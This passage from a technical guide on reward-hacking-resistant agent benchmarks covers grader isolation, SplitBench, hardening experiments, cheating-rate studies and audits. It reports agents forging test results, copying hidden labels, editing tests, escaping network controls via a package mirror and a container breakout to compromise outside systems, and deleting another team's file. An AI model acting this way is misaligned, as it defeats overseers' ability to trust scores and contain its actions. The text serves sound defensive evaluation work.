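| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The unweighted average over the 13 models doubled from 4.6% to 9.2%. For the two Claude models in the table, the increase is too small to be significant on its own. In Thaman's interpretation, agents turn to shortcuts when honest work becomes long enough relative to cheating, and the opportunities for cheating stayed the same. The second claim is doubtful because the harder variants contain more decoys, which Thaman's file-access policy lists among the material that agents might exploit. Tighter time limits may also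 have contributed to the increase.

All 13 models date from 2024 and 2025, and the newest is Claude Opus 4.5. The rates may be quite different for the models of late 2026, which can complete much longer tasks and may complete a five-step chain easily. An author repeating the measurement would need about 550 chains of each length to distinguish a rate of 4% from one of 8%.

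## Separating the grader from the agent's environment

When a grader loads the agent's classifier or runs its repair script, the agent's code runs after the agent has stopped, alongside whatever the grader keeps in the same environment. The code can read any expected answers stored there, and if a test program records a pass in a file there, the code may be able to write the same record. The task's author should therefore assume that the agent controls the environment where its submission runs, and make sure that nothing the submitted code can write there decides the score.

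Separation is easy when the artefact is plain data. A grader can read a cleaned table or a list of trace IDs as text and compare it with the recomputed result on its own machine, without running any of the agent's code. But some files that look like data can contain code, such as the invented classifier's `model.pkl`, which can run code when Python loads it. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) found this weakness repeatedly in a study of reward hacking on three benchmarks. The fix is to load the model in a sandbox, send it the hidden records without their labels, and compute F1 outside it from the returned predictions.

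### Six classes of fault

Houlamy and colleagues sort the documented attacks on graders into six classes. Each has a repair, although the last repair is incomplete.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The agent or its code can read expected answers or hidden tests | Keep them off every machine where either one runs |
| Forged results | The grader believes a success report that the submitted code could have written | Collect output values and judge them elsewhere |
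| Tampering with checks | The agent can change the tests, the scoring code or the tools they use | Grade on a clean image with the author's own copies |
| Interference between cases | Files or processes left by one test affect the next | Use a fresh environment for each case |
| Malicious output | The output overloads or misleads the program that reads it | Set a strict format and limit size, memory and time |
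| Misuse of access | The agent reaches services it doesn't need, or misuses one it does | Allow only listed sites, or no network at all |

These faults are widespread. Houlamy and colleagues report that BenchJack, an automated auditor published in May 2026, got near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving their tasks.

Misuse of permitted access is the hardest to prevent because a network filter usually controls which sites an agent can reach, not what it does there. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations got past the network controls through a package mirror they had permission to use. They then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while searching for material related to their tasks. Most tasks with recomputing graders don't need network access, so designers can turn it off.

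### Three places to run the tests

The weakest arrangement is to run the tests in the agent's own container after the agent has stopped. Terminal-Bench 2.0 does this, as does SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs. METR's Task Standard also scores inside the agent's container but runs the scoring code under a separate user account. Inspect AI, the framework of Britain's AI Security Institute, runs the scoring program outside the sandbox, but when that program has to run the agent's code, it typically does so in the sandbox where the agent worked.

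This arrangement needs few extra resources and lets the grader test a service that the agent left running. But the tests then depend on tools, settings and background processes that the agent may have changed, deliberately or not. Separate user accounts protect some files, but they do not return the machine to a clean state.

A fresh container removes these leftovers. The SWE-bench harness applies the agent's patch in a new container, and DeepSWE uses Harbor's separate grading environment. But the submission still runs alongside the tests and can affect their results. SWE-bench, for example, determines the result from a log that the submitted code can also write to. Houlamy and colleagues cite an experiment in which other researchers moved Terminal-Bench tests to a clean container and repeatedly hardened them. The strongest attacker that could read the tests still succeeded in 63% of its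 attempts.

In October 2026, Harbor's developers proposed an intermediate solution, which Terminal-Bench has begun to adopt. A tool called the Rewardkit Worker runs the submission under a restricted user account inside the grading container. The expected answers are in the same container, so keeping them secret depends on file permissions and on the operating system enforcing them.

The strongest arrangement keeps the expected answers outside the environment where the submission runs. *MirrorCode* does this by comparing the outputs of the rebuilt and original programs outside the agent's containers. SplitBench, a grading framework by Houlamy and colleagues, does the same for tasks from existing benchmarks.

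### How SplitBench grades a task

In one DeepSWE task, the agent has to extend the interpreter for ABS, a small scripting language, so that ABS code can take every second character of a string. The expression `"abcdef"[::2]` should return "ace". SplitBench grades the work in six steps.

1. After the agent stops, SplitBench shuts down its environment and compares the interpreter's source folder with the original. It captures only the files that changed, and leaves out test files and compiled files.
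2. It copies the captured files onto a clean image of the original project and builds the interpreter there. Tools that the agent changed elsewhere on its machine stay behind.
3. It sends this new environment the expression `"abcdef"[::2]`, without the expected result.
4. A small program called an adapter runs the expression in the agent's interpreter and returns the type and value of the result. It contains no expected answers and makes no judgment.
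5. SplitBench checks that the reply has the declared format and size.
6. The grader, outside the environment, compares the returned value with "ace".

The complete task has 109 such inputs in four groups. Each group runs in its own copy of the environment, which has no network access and which SplitBench deletes afterwards. The submitted code could take over the adapter and invent a reply, but a report that all tests passed would be useless because the reply has to contain the right values for expressions that the code first receives during grading.

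The grader's code can therefore be public. Only the hidden data and the random seed the operator chooses for each run must stay secret. Verdicts are also easy to audit, because SplitBench stores the returned values and anyone with the hidden data can judge them again.

The protection depends on how hard the expected values are to guess. If every test expects "yes" or "no", or an error already stated in the task description, the submitted code may return the right answers without doing the work. A task author can make guessing harder by requiring more detailed outputs and by drawing some inputs at random after the agent has stopped.

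The arrangement also takes more code. For the ABS task, the adapter is 57 lines of Python and 244 lines of Go, and the grader is another 259 lines of Python. Anyone writing a new task has to write most of the comparison anyway, so the extra work is mainly the adapter.

### Which tasks fit, and how well the verdicts agree

Houlamy and colleagues had one AI agent convert each task and another look for flaws in the conversion, at a median cost of about $10 per task. They converted 180 of 202 tasks, including 112 of DeepSWE's 113 but only 68 of Terminal-Bench's 89. Of the 22 that failed to convert, 14 did not suit the design:

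- five needed special privileges or system folders
- four set a speed target
- three asked for a running process
- two had deliverables that did not fit into any defined folder.

The other eight had problems such as excessive size or a reference solution that failed its own tests. SplitBench can't grade speed because the submission controls everything in its environment, including the clock readings.

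The conversion is also incomplete for 87 of the DeepSWE tasks. These tasks include regression tests, sometimes thousands of them, which check that old features still work. SplitBench accepts the reported outcomes of these tests, so a submission could forge them. Forging them isn't enough to pass a task, though, because SplitBench still checks the requested feature by its returned values.

To check the conversions, Houlamy and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol attempt the tasks, then graded the same files with the original grader and SplitBench's. The verdicts agreed in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons, or 98.7%. In 12 of the 18 disagreements, the agent had changed the project's tests to suit its own code or added tests that did not compile. The original grader used those tests, while SplitBench used the benchmark's own. In five others, the original grader had passed work even though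 its tests crashed, and in the last, the submitted program behaved differently from run to run.

Agreement shows only that the conversion preserved the original standard, which may itself be wrong. The 98.7% also leaves out seven submissions that SplitBench rejected before grading because two conversions wrongly refused a type of file link. Restricting what the agent may deliver can cause false fails like these, so the restrictions need testing too.

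### Why a quarter of the attacks still passed

Houlamy and colleagues used the same attacks to find loose tests and to test SplitBench itself. In the worst case, the attacker, Claude Opus 5.5, could read all the grading code but not the hidden data, and SplitBench rejected 126 of 168 completed attempts (75%). It rejected 84% when the attacker had only a general description of the design.

Of the 42 passes in the worst case, 33 satisfied tests that were too loose, five relied on answers that were already public, and one relied on a comment in the grading code that gave away the answer. In the other three, the submitted code produced the expected replies without the implementation the task required. None of the 42 came from a flaw in SplitBench itself.

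Those tests were already loose before conversion. A conversion keeps every original test and adds none, so SplitBench has the same gaps. Across both levels of knowledge, 47 attempts on at least 34 tasks passed in this way. Of these, 40 also passed under the original graders, and the other seven failed there for unrelated reasons. Separation ensures that the author's tests decide the result, but preventing these wrong passes requires better tests.

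The 75% is not a general measure of security, because the attacker made only one attempt per task at each level of knowledge, and a persistent attacker might find more weaknesses. The instructions also forbade the attacker to escape its container or attack the network components, and the model's safeguards stopped 12 of the 180 worst-case attempts. SplitBench runs on Docker, whose containers share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system. The agents in the July incident used a known kernel vulnerability to break out of a container. Such an escape would defeat every boundary SplitBench sets up, so operators have to keep the isolation software patched or use virtual machines, which provide stronger isolation.

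A smaller trial suggests that the original graders are much weaker. Of 96 completed attacks on them, 71 passed, and SplitBench rejected 55 of those 71. But the model's safeguards intervened in another 264 attempts, so the 96 may not be typical.

### What isolation alone removes

Zheng and colleagues examined which isolation measures would have stopped reward hacking that had already happened. They studied 178 task packages with 419 episodes of reward hacking, mostly from Terminal-Bench 3. For each measure, they asked whether it alone would have made the agent's route impossible. They counted a task as protected against a class of fault only if the measure blocked every episode that used that class.

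A separate grading environment worked best by far, protecting 82 to 95% of the exposed tasks in each of four classes: leaked information, control over the grader's files, undeclared inputs to the grader, and scores from an untrusted source. Simpler measures gave partial protection. Keeping the grader's files hidden until grading time prevented most of the leaks. Running the agent under a restricted user account removed about half of the leaks and half of the routes to the grader's files. Making the task files read-only removed a third of those routes.

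Blocking the network removed only 2%, because nearly all of these agents used something on their own machine. The reduction would probably be larger for a benchmark whose answers are online.

No isolation measure helped when the grader treated a crash or unreadable output as a pass, or when it accepted work that did not do what the task intended. One Terminal-Bench 3 task asked for a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. The separate grader rebuilt the agent's project from scratch, but the project's own files turned off the check the grader relied on, so an invalid proof received full marks. The fix is for the grader to use its own proof checker settings. In another task, the agent had to work out which telecom records belonged to the same customer. It downloaded the hidden labels from a public repository and submitted a file of groups copied from them. The file's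 format and content were both correct, so no check of the file could detect the copying.

These percentages come from an analysis of past runs, so they don't account for the possibility that an agent will look for another route when one is closed. The real reduction could be smaller.

The record of a run also needs protection. Zheng and colleagues' system records events from outside the agent's control. It correctly classified 96% of the 126 test runs on which it gave a verdict. A language model that was given only the task, the agent's transcript and the score was correct 36% of the time.

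### Thaman's hardening experiment

Thaman tested isolation on running agents. The baseline imitates common practice, with checking scripts and metadata in the agent's workspace. Four measures made it harder to cheat:

- Randomised files have random names or carry a nonce.
- Step verification checks intermediate files, for example by recomputing their hashes.
- Reduced file access removes the metadata. The agent gets a read-only folder of inputs, an output folder and a scratch folder that the grader ignores.
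- Hardened boundaries put the grader outside the sandbox, protect the harness and specification files, and reject output in the wrong format.

| Condition | Reward-hacking rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6.5% | |
| Randomised files | 5.2% | 20.0% |
| Step verification | 4.4% | 32.3% |
| Reduced file access | 4.1% | 36.9% |
| Hardened boundaries | 3.8% | 41.5% |
| All four | 0.8% | 87.7% |

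The task success rate was 83.2% at baseline and 82.8% with all four measures, a difference well within chance variation. An agent can still pass after a shortcut is removed if it is able to do the task without it. When the grader's index file was removed from the workspace, o3 solved the log task in which it had previously copied the trace IDs.

The four separate reductions add up to 8.5 percentage points, more than the whole baseline rate, so some of the measures must block the same tricks. If each had cut the rate by its own percentage regardless of the others, all four together would have left

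6.5% × 0.80 × 0.68 × 0.63 × 0.58 ≈ 1.3%

The measured 0.8% is a little better than that, so an author has good reason to combine these measures. Reducing file access is probably the best first step, since it mostly means moving files and achieves nearly as much as hardening boundaries.

It's less clear which of the hardening measures reduced cheating. Thaman's general description places the final grader outside the sandbox in every run, but this separation also appears among the hardening measures, so some or all of the 41.5% may come from the strict formats and protected files. The experiment also shows only that agents cheated less when they had fewer opportunities, not that they were less inclined to cheat.

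### How often agents cheat

On a well-isolated benchmark, cheating may hardly affect the scores. *OWE-Bench* used language models to review all 2,912 runs, with each counted finding checked by hand, and found exploit attempts in 38 of them (1.3%). Gemini 4 Argon had the highest rate, at 5.3% (11 of 208 runs). Tampering with the grader never raised a score, because the grader uses its own clean copies of the source and checking code. Eight attempts of other kinds earned some credit, but setting those scores to zero lowered no model's average by more than 0.13 points and changed no ranks.

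Other tests find far more cheating. The safety-testing company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on December 1, 2026, to measure how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini 4 Neon's rate is 8.0%. A Ukrainian news report by InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

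Grok 4.7 also took part in *OWE-Bench*, where its rate can't have been higher than Argon's 5.3%. The tenfold difference between the two tests comes from what they count and the opportunities for dishonesty they offer, rather than from a change in the model.

*OWE-Bench* counts attempts to raise the score without doing the engineering. Gray Swan also counts crossing a boundary or reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one of its scenarios, an agent had to free up space in a shared cache and deleted a large file that another team was still using. That is bad conduct, but not necessarily an attack on a grader. UK AISI, the institute behind Inspect AI, defines cheating as leaving the permitted scope or doing something the rules explicitly prohibit. The institute uses a language model to find such cases and treats its figures as lower bounds. NIST (2025) argues that the validity of a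 score depends on whether the agent violated the evaluator's intent, not on whether it meant to.

The wording of the instructions can also change how often agents cheat. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and had each run audited. The cheating rate was 33.0% with the ordinary prompt and 8.5% with a prompt that listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure. For four models, however, a warning increased cheating. In Prasad and colleagues' prediction tasks, a warning helped much less.

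Finally, the rates are shares of different things.

| Source | Rate | Share of |
|---|---|---|
| *OWE-Bench* | 1.3% | All runs, including failed attempts to cheat |
| Gray Swan | 0.8 to 62.8%, by model | Runs in 25 scenarios that test for cheating |
| Thaman, baseline | 6.5% | Runs in a workspace with shortcuts within reach |
| Kouremetis, ordinary prompt | 37.1% | Passing runs only |
| Zheng and colleagues | 69% | 456 runs in a collection built to study reward hacking |

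Comparing models is reasonable within a single test that uses the same tasks, prompt and detection method. But to judge whether a benchmark's scores can be believed, a reader needs to know how much they change once cheated passes no longer count. In Kouremetis's tests, the average pass rate fell from 41.5% to 26.1%.

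## Testing a task before release

A grader is a program, so its author can test it on inputs with known answers. These inputs are trial submissions, and the author decides the correct verdict for each one before running the grader.

| Trial submission | Required verdict | Likely fault if the grader disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Pass | Nobody can do the task as set, or the grader rejects correct work |
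| Correct solution by another route | Pass | The grader requires something the specification leaves open |
| No files | Fail | The grader treats missing output as a pass |
| Unchanged starting files | Fail | The tests do not cover the requested work |
| Plausible wrong solutions | Fail | The tests are too loose, or the data never exercise the rule |
| Partial solution | Fail, or part of the credit | The grader checks only some of the deliverables |
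| Submission that games the check | Fail | An agent can earn a pass without doing the work |

The task author should first run the reference solution in the agent's environment, under the agent's time and memory limits, and on several generated instances. The other trials mean little until this solution passes. In two of the 202 tasks that Houlamy and colleagues tried to convert to SplitBench, the supplied solution failed the task's own tests.

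A reference solution can also pass when the task is faulty, because the person who wrote it usually wrote the grader too and made the same assumptions in both. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two tasks in which an agent could fail by following the instructions. Both come from ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that nine subject experts had helped check. One instruction was to analyse `ecg_1000hz.csv`, but the reference solution read a different file. The other was to list drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but the grader searched the list for ordinary drug names.

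The second correct solution should therefore come from someone who has only what the agent will have. A colleague is the best choice. A strong agent is cheaper, but a person has to confirm that its solution is right. The solution should also take a different route, for example by loading the logs into a database if the reference reads them line by line. If the second solution fails, the author has to find out whether the specification, the grader or the solution is wrong.

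The next two trials take almost no effort, and *OWE-Bench* builds them into every task. A missing or invalid submission must get the lowest possible score, and the unchanged starting solution must get the expected baseline score on the hardware the task specifies. In a coding task, a patch that only adds a comment is equivalent to leaving the files unchanged. Shahidi and colleagues tried such patches on 142 tasks at Meta, and their grader passed none of them. It also rejected every patch borrowed from another task and all padding of the same size as the real change, while passing all the code that Meta's engineers had merged.

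A practical way to test a task is to write a wrong solution for each rule in the specification. For the log-cleaning task, one could keep the wrong record of each duplicate pair, another could read timestamps in the wrong time zone, and a third could round halves down. If the first one passes, the task doesn't test the duplicate rule, perhaps because the logs contain no duplicates or because the grader doesn't compare those records.

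Houlamy and colleagues call such submissions mutants, and used them to test the checks that their conversions had changed most, such as numerical tolerances. They had the original graders, so they only had to check that the original and converted graders gave each mutant the same verdict. The author of a new task has no original grader and must work out the right verdict for each mutant.

To test partial solutions, Shahidi and colleagues submitted patches with only the first half of the files in each real change. Their grader passed 8–28% of these. Some of those passes may have been correct, because the missing files may have contained work the task didn't require. A task author who sees a partial solution pass should check what is missing. If the specification requires the missing work, the grader needs another test; otherwise, the reference solution does more than the task requires. If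 the grader gives partial credit, the author can submit several incomplete versions and check that the score rises as more of the work is done.

The last trial is an attack on the grader. The AI agents that converted tasks to SplitBench also wrote 429 attacks on them. The original graders accepted 230, including one that deleted a vulnerable file instead of repairing it. SplitBench, which keeps the expected answers away from the submitted code, accepted none. But a conversion was admitted only if it rejected these attacks, so this result is weak evidence about attacks that nobody had tried. An attacker who did not write the grader is likely to find more. In its trials, *OWE-Bench* instructed agents to maximise their scores without doing the engineering, and some attempts gave them access to the grader's source code.

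### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues turned their conditions for a sound evaluation into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They drew on published reports of faults, their own experience and a review of 17 widely used benchmarks. The checklist has 43 items in three parts:

- Ten items cover task validity. They ask, for example, whether leftovers from one task can affect the next, whether the agent can reach the answers, and whether the environment stays fixed after release.
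- Twenty items cover outcome validity, and which of them apply depends on the grader. If it searches a reply for the right answer, an agent must not be able to pass by listing every possible answer. If it compares the final state of a system, it must accept every state that a correct solution could produce.
- Thirteen items cover reporting, including statistical significance, comparisons with baselines and the effect of known flaws.

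One item is for authors to inspect odd results in pilot runs. An easy task that agents consistently fail may be impossible. If agents succeed only on the hard tasks, those tasks may contain a shortcut.

Zhu and colleagues scored ten benchmarks and ran experiments to confirm the faults they found. They also applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on vulnerable websites. Most of the faults in the table would have shown up in one of the trials above.

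| Benchmark | Fault | Effect | Trial that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | On impossible tasks, leaving everything unchanged counts as success | A do-nothing agent passed 38% | No reply |
| SWE-Lancer | The agent can replace the tests inside a password-protected archive without the password | 100% without solving a task | Gaming the check |
| WebArena | The grader ignores irrelevant additions and accepts some empty replies | Scores 1.4 to 5.2 points too high | No reply, or a reply with wrong additions |
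| OSWorld, browser tasks | Changes to live websites broke 13 of 46 tasks | One agent's score 28 points too low | Reference solution, run again after release |
| CVE-Bench | An attack counts if the command `SLEEP` appears anywhere in the database log | Scores 32.5 points too high | A plausible wrong attack |

The τ-bench fault would have been easy to find and is easy to fix. When the right response is to refuse, the grader can require the refusal to name the rule, so an empty reply fails.

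The checklist gives each item one point, so a benchmark can meet most items and still have a fault that makes its scores meaningless, as SWE-Lancer did. The checklist is more useful as a list of things to test than as a grade. All ten benchmarks also had gaps in their reporting, and for eight of them the reporting left out weaknesses in design or implementation.

Weak tests can change rankings as well as scores. *UTBoost* (2025) added generated tests to SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified and corrected the program that reads the test results. It identified 176 wrong patches that had passed on Lite and 169 on Verified. Rescoring changed 18 of 44 rankings on Lite and 11 of 45 on Verified. The top two entries on Verified had scored 55.0% and 54.2%, but they tied at 53.6% after losing seven and three of the 500 tasks, respectively.

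Some of these benchmarks have since changed. Zhu and colleagues repaired CVE-Bench and fixed a second fault, which they noticed when agents in trial runs consistently succeeded at one type of attack. The attack was supposed to make a website contact a forbidden server, but the agents could contact the server directly. Blocking direct contact lowered the agents' success rates by 10%. OSWorld now has a more reliable subset called OSWorld-Verified, and other researchers have published the stricter KernelBench-Verified. *UTBoost* provides additional tests for SWE-bench, but OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified instead of repairing it. Since old and repaired versions often have similar names, anyone who quotes a score should say which version it comes from.

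### Testing the benchmark as a whole

Every task can pass its trials and the benchmark can still fail to distinguish good agents from bad ones. Shahidi and colleagues check for this by running models whose relative strength they think they know. Their system, Benchmark Factory, uses an AI agent to build benchmarks and accepts one only if it meets two rules:

1. Each stronger model passes at least 5 percentage points more tasks than each weaker one. Models of similar strength share a tier, and the rule does not compare them.
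2. Every model's pass rate lies between 10% and 85%, because a benchmark that is nearly impossible or nearly solved can't reveal much about their differences.

When a benchmark fails, the building agent changes it and tries again. It first changes how it selects tasks, and adjusts the pass mark only as a last resort. It may not change the grader or the expected order of the models without outside evidence, because otherwise it could produce any result it needed. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 and the supposedly weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 70% and 68% of the tasks, respectively. The building agent switched to larger code changes, with three to six files and at least 50 lines, and the pass rates fell to 67% and 59%.

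To find out whether the rules reject bad benchmarks, Shahidi and colleagues broke some on purpose.

| Deliberate fault | Pass rates | Rule that rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial tasks, with at most five changed lines | 91–95% | Both |
| Grader compares the work with another task's reference | 0% | Both |
| Grader reads only the agent's own account | 90–96% | Range |
| Grader has no reference code | 90–100% | Range |
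| Score depends only on the length of the patch | 54–65% | Order |
| Pass mark of 10 out of 100 | 98–100% | Range |

The rules rejected all six broken graders, but they also rejected the real grader on the same small set of 52 tasks. It met the 5-point margin for only three of the five pairs of models. Before rescoring, Shahidi and colleagues had fixed a looser rule that let a setup miss the margin if its average scores ordered at least four pairs correctly. The real grader ordered all five pairs correctly and passed, while the broken graders still failed.

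Random variation makes the 5-point margin hard to meet on a small benchmark. Suppose one model is truly 8 points better than another, and they get different verdicts on 20 of 100 tasks. The measured difference has a standard error of about 4.4 points, so it will fall short of 5 points about one time in four. A benchmark with several pairs of models to compare will fail more often, even if nothing is wrong with it. False passes were rare when the researchers shuffled results so that no model was really better. At most 0.22% of simulated benchmarks passed on the first attempt, and at most 1.4% passed within five.

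The range rule is a weaker safeguard than the table suggests. The grader that read only the agents' accounts ranked the models correctly and failed the rule because its scores were too high. It would have passed if the pass mark had been exactly 94 out of 100. The rule can also lead to the wrong fix. In an early benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% because its model name was invalid. The building agent mistook this for poor ability and lowered the pass mark from 80 to 60. The researchers later withdrew that benchmark, and the system now checks that every model ran before interpreting a score.

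### The circularity objection

Benchmark Factory changes a benchmark until it ranks models in the expected order, then treats that ranking as evidence that the benchmark is sound. The ranking might reflect quirks of those models instead of their ability to write code. Shahidi and colleagues raise this objection themselves and respond by testing on models and settings they had not used to build the benchmark.

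On new tasks drawn from five accepted benchmarks after their definitions were frozen, GPT-5.5 passed 65.8% and the older GPT-5.4 passed 60.5%, a difference of 5.3 points (95% interval 1.6 to 8.9). Both came from a different developer than the Claude models used in construction and ran in a different agent harness. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 60.6% with high reasoning effort and 54.4% with low effort, a difference of 6.2 points (2.2 to 10.2). In nine of the ten comparisons within single benchmarks, the newer model or the higher effort setting scored higher, as expected. GPT-5.5 was also the grader and may have favoured its own work, but this could not explain the difference between the two Opus settings.

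This is a good answer to the objection that the ranking of models holds only for those used to build the benchmark. It doesn't show that individual verdicts are right, because even a grader that never saw the code ranked the models correctly. Experts rated 30 tasks from the benchmarks' pools and considered six of them poor.

Requiring models to score in an expected order can also hide a real discovery. The system rejected one candidate benchmark because a supposedly weaker model kept beating a stronger one. The evidence for a true reversal was weak, but some models are better at certain work than their reputation suggests. In another case, Sonnet 4.6 was at least as good as Opus 4.6 according to three graders and a check that ran the code, so the researchers put the two models in the same tier.

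Developers of recomputing graders can use both rules to detect possible faults. An unexpected order is a good reason to read the logs and rerun the trial submissions. If these checks reveal no fault, the developers should keep the tasks and report the result.

### What selecting hard tasks does to scores

*OWE-Bench* took task proposals from experts with a postgraduate degree, at least ten years' experience, or both. Maintainers reviewed each proposal before the expert built the task. Roughly 400 finished tasks passed automated checks of their structure, instructions and scoring. Reviewers then examined the grading, resistance to attacks and difficulty, and each task needed approval from three people. Only 26 of the roughly 400 made it into the benchmark.

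Under the difficulty rule, a task was rejected in its current form if a frontier agent's average score over three attempts reached two-thirds of the way from the baseline to the estimated ceiling. To make sure that an agent could not do well just by adapting existing work, the experts also ran the closest public tools where possible. None scored above 0.259 against a ceiling of 1.

Rejecting easier tasks makes sense because a task that every model solves can't rank them, but it changes what a low score means. Suppose an agent averages 90% on 60 of 100 candidate tasks and 40% on the other 40. Rejecting the 60 easier tasks lowers its overall average from 70% to 40%, although the agent hasn't changed. *OWE-Bench* acknowledges this effect and doesn't present its results as a measure of typical engineering work. Its top score of 54.6% therefore shows how much room for improvement remains on these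 26 tasks, and can't support a claim that agents do about half of an engineer's job.

Selection can also concentrate faulty tasks, since agents fail impossible tasks too. If 5% of the candidates are impossible and the difficulty rule removes 60% of the sound ones, the impossible tasks make up

5 / (5 + 0.4 × 95) ≈ 12%

of what remains. This makes careful review more important for a hard benchmark than for an easy one. *OWE-Bench* had its three reviewers, and its researchers also checked every run afterwards for unfair failures.

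The rule may also put the models used for selection at a disadvantage, because it removes tasks on which they did well but keeps tasks on which only other models would have done well. *OWE-Bench* reduced this bias by using four models from two developers: GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. Claude Fable 5.2, which leads the ranking by 10.4 points, was not among them. It may well be the best model anyway, but some of its lead over Astra could come from the selection.

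Three attempts also give a noisy average. If an agent's scores on a task have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of three has a standard error of about 11.5 points. A task with a true average of 70% would be kept about 39% of the time, and one with a true average of 60% would be rejected about 28% of the time. Some tasks are kept because the agents happened to score low, so scores on those tasks will tend to rise when the same agents try again.

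Authors who filter tasks by difficulty should publish how many sound tasks they removed and what the agents scored on them, so that readers can estimate the score on the unfiltered set. Running a new model on the removed tasks as well would show whether it leads other models only on the selected tasks.

### Automated audits and human review

Language models can now look for many of these faults before release. BenchGuard, by Tu and colleagues, gives a model a task's instruction, reference solution, grader and environment settings, and asks it to find contradictions between them. It found 12 faults in ScienceAgentBench that the benchmark's authors then confirmed, including the two mismatches described above.

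BixBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, provides a better test of what an audit by AI models misses. Experts had independently revised 17 of 50 tasks, and the researchers broke these revisions down into 24 issues. Five models together identified 20 of the issues (83.3%), while the best single model identified 13 (54.2%). The whole audit cost $14.38, or about 29 cents per task, and took less than 12 minutes.

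The five models produced 383 findings, many of them duplicates. Of the 272 that did not match an expert's revision, Tu and colleagues considered 24 strong candidates for real faults, and these described five distinct problems. Sorting the findings took under an hour, which is little work for 50 tasks. The number of matches with the experts doesn't measure how many findings are correct, because the experts missed faults too. In one task, the reference solution dropped two samples, a step that the instruction did not mention. All five models noticed this, but the experts had not marked it. In another task, the experts added a rule about the format of the answer, although the grader already accepted either format.

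*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* describes a similar system that can also run commands and read logs of earlier attempts. The system reported major faults in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. People who checked a sample of 56 major findings fully confirmed 73% and found 91% at least partly right. The sample came from 12 prominent benchmarks, so the confirmation rate may differ on others.

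The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently proposed fixes to 22 tasks, from which the researchers extracted 21 issues. The system found 14 of them. On the benchmarks audited both with and without logs, reading the task files alone revealed only about half of the major faults that the system found with logs. An author should therefore run a few agents on a new task before auditing it.

Human review has a mixed record as well. Three experts had approved each problem in SWE-bench Verified, yet OpenAI found faults in most of the ones it later audited. OpenAI also ran two reviews of 286 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that an automatic filter had flagged. In one, five engineers reviewed each task. In the other, agents investigated the tasks and a researcher made the final decision. The engineers judged 49 more tasks broken than the agent review did. The largest difference was in tests that checked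 too little, which the engineers found in 9.4% of the whole benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. Such tests let wrong work pass, and relying on the agents alone would have left many of them in place. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged.

Repeated review by agents can also miss faults. In the SplitBench project, a reviewing agent found something to correct in 173 of 180 conversions, including a security problem in 67. It then approved two that were still faulty, the one with the answer in a comment and one that should have graded a package server but never tested it. Houlamy and colleagues found both when they attacked the finished tasks, and they think a careful human reader would have caught them.

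An automated audit costs about 30 cents a task, so there is little reason not to run one after every change. Audits are particularly good at comparing long files line by line, which people do badly. A person should decide which findings are real, because more than a quarter of the major ones in the checked sample were not fully correct. Human reviewers can then spend most of their time checking whether the tests cover enough and whether an expert in the field would read the instruction the same way, since audits are worst at judging these.

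## Repeats, costs and checks once the benchmark is run

An automated audit of a task costs about 30 cents. Running agents on the task costs far more, which limits how many tasks, repeats and models an author can afford.

*OWE-Bench* lists the average model charges per attempt for its fourteen models. They range from $1.37 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to $234.63 for GPT-6 Astra and add up to $1,037.20. Each model made eight attempts at each of 26 tasks, or 208 attempts, so the leaderboard cost about

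208 × $1,037.20 ≈ $216,000

Evaluating a single model cost between $285 and $48,800. Models that cost more to run did not reliably perform better. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first at $105.08 per attempt, while Grok 4.7 scored 7.0% at $146.28 per attempt.

These figures exclude hardware costs. On seven tasks, the agent has a graphics processor for the whole run, and Gemini 4 Carbon used the most time on them, 714 hours. At an assumed $4 an hour, that adds about $2,900 to its $40,700 in model charges.

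Smaller benchmarks are expensive too. Thaman paid $5 to $50 per episode, which limited the sample sizes. Distinguishing a reward-hacking rate of 4% from one of 8% takes 550 chains of each length, which would cost $2,750 to $27,500 at those prices.

Building a benchmark also takes agent runs. Each round of Shahidi and colleagues' system takes about 480 runs, with four models each attempting about 120 tasks. The system accepted one benchmark after 960 runs and another after about 2,400. Converting an existing grader is cheaper. Houlamy and colleagues paid a median of about $10 per task, less than a tenth of the price of one *OWE-Bench* attempt by Fable 5.2.

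The cost of people's time is harder to estimate in dollars. *OWE-Bench*'s experts built about fifteen tasks for each one it kept. After release, someone also has to replace leaked cases. If the author replaces a whole task, every model on the leaderboard has to attempt the new one. Eight attempts by each of the fourteen models would cost about $8,300 at average prices, and some older models may no longer be available.

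Replacing only the hidden cases is much cheaper if the author has saved the deliverables, because the grader can run the saved programs on the new cases without new agent runs. This doesn't work when the deliverable is a set of answers for the old cases, as in four of *OWE-Bench*'s forecasting tasks. Asking for a program instead of a table of answers can therefore save a lot of money later.

### Tasks, repeats or hidden cases

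Fable 5.2 scored 54.6%, with a 95% interval of about ±8.4 points. That interval is 1.96 standard errors, so the standard error is 4.3 points, and the model's average scores on the 26 tasks have a standard deviation of

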